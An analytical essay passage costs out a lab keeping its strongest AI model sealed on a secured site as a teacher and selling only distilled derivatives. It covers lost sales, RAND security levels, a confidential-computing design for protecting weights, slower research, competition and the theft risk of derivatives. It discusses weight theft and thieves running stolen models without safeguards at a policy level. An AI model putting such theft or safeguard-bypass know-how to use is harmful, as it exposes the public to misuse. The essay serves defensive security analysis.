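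If the lab can sell everything its chips produce, the customers it loses no longer affect the result. The same $1.8 billion of chip time earns $10 billion with the larger model and $7.6 billion with the cheaper one, so the lab loses $2.4 billion, as the last row shows. If both models earn the same per dollar of chip time, as Nesov's smaller Opus implies, there is no loss. But the lab would then need to find $6.5 billion of new demand for its cheaper model each year.

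Sealing the largest model therefore costs the lab least during a chip shortage, when other customers are waiting for the chips. Once the lab has enough chips to serve those customers as well as the largest model's users, the loss returns to between $5.5 billion and $6.5 billion.

### The cost of a secured site

A lab that trains derivatives would train the large model, generate data with it and train students from it even if it also sold access to the model. Nesov's guess for Mythos 5 implies about three months of pretraining on 200,000 H100s, which would cost about $860 million at $2 per chip-hour. Writing a trillion tokens of training data, the example in the previous section, would cost up to $12.5 million. Since the lab would pay for this work anyway, sealing the model adds only the extra expense of doing it securely.

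RAND (2024) sets out what that would involve. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Dedicated devices for the weights, guarded or locked buildings, interfaces that make copying harder |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the output rate, encrypted computing, no personal devices nearby |
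| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, highly trusted suppliers only |

The number of independent layers of protection also rises, from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach level 5, and said more research was needed before a lab could serve customers at that level. A sealed teacher has no customers. RAND was also more optimistic in its later proposal for secure data centres.

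The encrypted computing in the table, usually called confidential computing, protects the weights while a chip is using them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that works roughly like this:

1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and approves the program that may use them.
2. When a machine starts, its hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs a record of the result.
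3. A separate system checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the program is the approved one.
4. The AI chip decrypts the weights inside its own private memory, where not even the machine's operating system can read them.
5. The chip encrypts its results before sending them out.

If a chip's private memory holds the weights in decrypted form, the chip can read them during decode without decrypting them again. The main slowdown should then come from encrypting data that enters or leaves a chip. A teacher running on 72 chips has to exchange partial results between them in every layer, so the delay could be larger than for a model on a single chip. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of links between chips.

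Even a large slowdown would cost little compared with the lost sales. The 73 racks in the previous section, which could write a trillion tokens in a month, would cost about $152 million to rent for a year at $3.30 per chip-hour. If the lab needed them for only four months and could not use them for customers the rest of the year, about $101 million of the rent would go to idle months. If encryption halved their speed, the racks could still finish the work in eight months for the same rent.

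Guards, inspections and special equipment would add to the cost. If they doubled the cost of the racks, the lab would pay another $152 million a year. With the cost of the idle time, the total is about $250 million, or 4% of the $6.5 billion in lost sales and about a tenth of the $2.4 billion.

The training cluster could be much harder to secure than the site where the teacher works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a lab may want to keep a dangerous model's weights confidential from the start of pretraining, so that even its own staff cannot access them directly. In Nesov's example, that means securing 200,000 chips for three months, compared with about 5,300 for writing the trillion tokens. If the precautions made the cluster 10% less productive, the same training run would cost about $96 million more and take ten days longer. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company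 had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

### Slower research

A lab's own staff also use its best model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that AI that helps build better AI is central to its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at this. Sealing the model so that it only generates data would take it away from the staff working on this.

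The lab could let employees send requests to the secured site, but the replies would add up to a lot of outgoing text. Suppose 3,000 employees each run agents that write 10 million tokens a day. In a year they would produce about 11 trillion tokens, or 25 terabytes, which is two and a half times the size of the teacher's weights. An upload limit could not allow that much unless the lab compressed the text heavily, for example to about 1.4 terabytes at one bit per token. An intruder could also use the model through any employee's account.

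Experts disagree about how much strict security slows people down. Some of the 32 RAND interviewed thought a lab could not protect its weights without cutting authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces would let researchers query the model without being able to copy it, but work that changes the weights, such as reinforcement learning, needs closer access. At the highest security level, engineers might have to leave a serious fault unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to diagnose it.

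Even a short delay matters when models are replaced so quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it earned about $2 billion in gross profit in that time. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. If a secured site delayed each new derivative by a month and competitors kept to their own schedules, a derivative that would have been the lab's leading product for four months would lose about a quarter of that time.

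### Competitors who keep selling

The worked example assumes that 30% of the largest model's use goes to competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and thinks one reason was that customers disliked several of its recent Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Customers of a lab that had sealed its best model would have even more reason to switch to a competitor.

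Competition from open models would put pressure on the derivative's price. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models from three periods, using each period's benchmarks. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, which began with models built for long tasks, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on the study's combined measure, though the researchers still preferred Fable for their own work. If competition forced the lab to sell its derivative for 30% of the teacher's old price instead of half, the loss in the worked example would rise from $6.5 billion to $7.9 billion.

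Leading labs have not acted together so far. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because the model might be capable of cyberattacks, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. Anthropic has some legal freedom to accept a loss. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of others it affects.

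If all the leading labs sealed their best models at once, customers would have less reason to leave. If customers kept up all their usage at half the price, the loss would be $5 billion. It might be smaller, because each lab could charge more for a derivative when nobody sold anything better.

### A derivative worth stealing

A distilled model good enough to keep most of the teacher's customers would also be valuable to a thief, and it would be easier to steal than the teacher. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* calls deployed models "prime targets" because they connect to outside networks. In its 2024 report, RAND left distillation off its list of protective measures because there was little evidence that it worked, though it said the method might prove useful.

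A better derivative reduces the sales a lab loses by sealing the teacher, but it also reduces the security the lab gains. If the derivative is good enough to keep 90% of the use at 80% of the old price, the loss in the worked example falls from $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion. But a thief who stole that derivative would get most of what made the teacher valuable.

Two models can be similar at ordinary work but differ in how dangerous they are. Opus 5, which Anthropic deliberately did not train on cybersecurity tasks, was far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. A lab that controls what the teacher writes for its students can likewise leave out dangerous material.

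If a model's weights are stolen, keeping a skill out of them gives more protection than blocking requests for it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release Astra widely but initially limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. If ordinary customers and testers use the same weights, a thief could run the model without the limits. A derivative that had never learned those skills would be less dangerous if stolen, although the thief could try to train it further.

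The gap can close quickly, however, as it did when Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on a test of cyberattack scenarios. Programming skill probably carries over to attacking software, so leaving material about cyberattacks out of training may not be enough. A lab would have to test each new derivative with its safeguards switched off to judge how much security sealing the teacher added.

Even a temporary gap between a teacher and its derivative could be useful. If the derivative is six months behind at finding and exploiting software flaws, the lab can use the teacher to find those flaws and give developers six months to fix them before a thief could have a model equally good at attacking.
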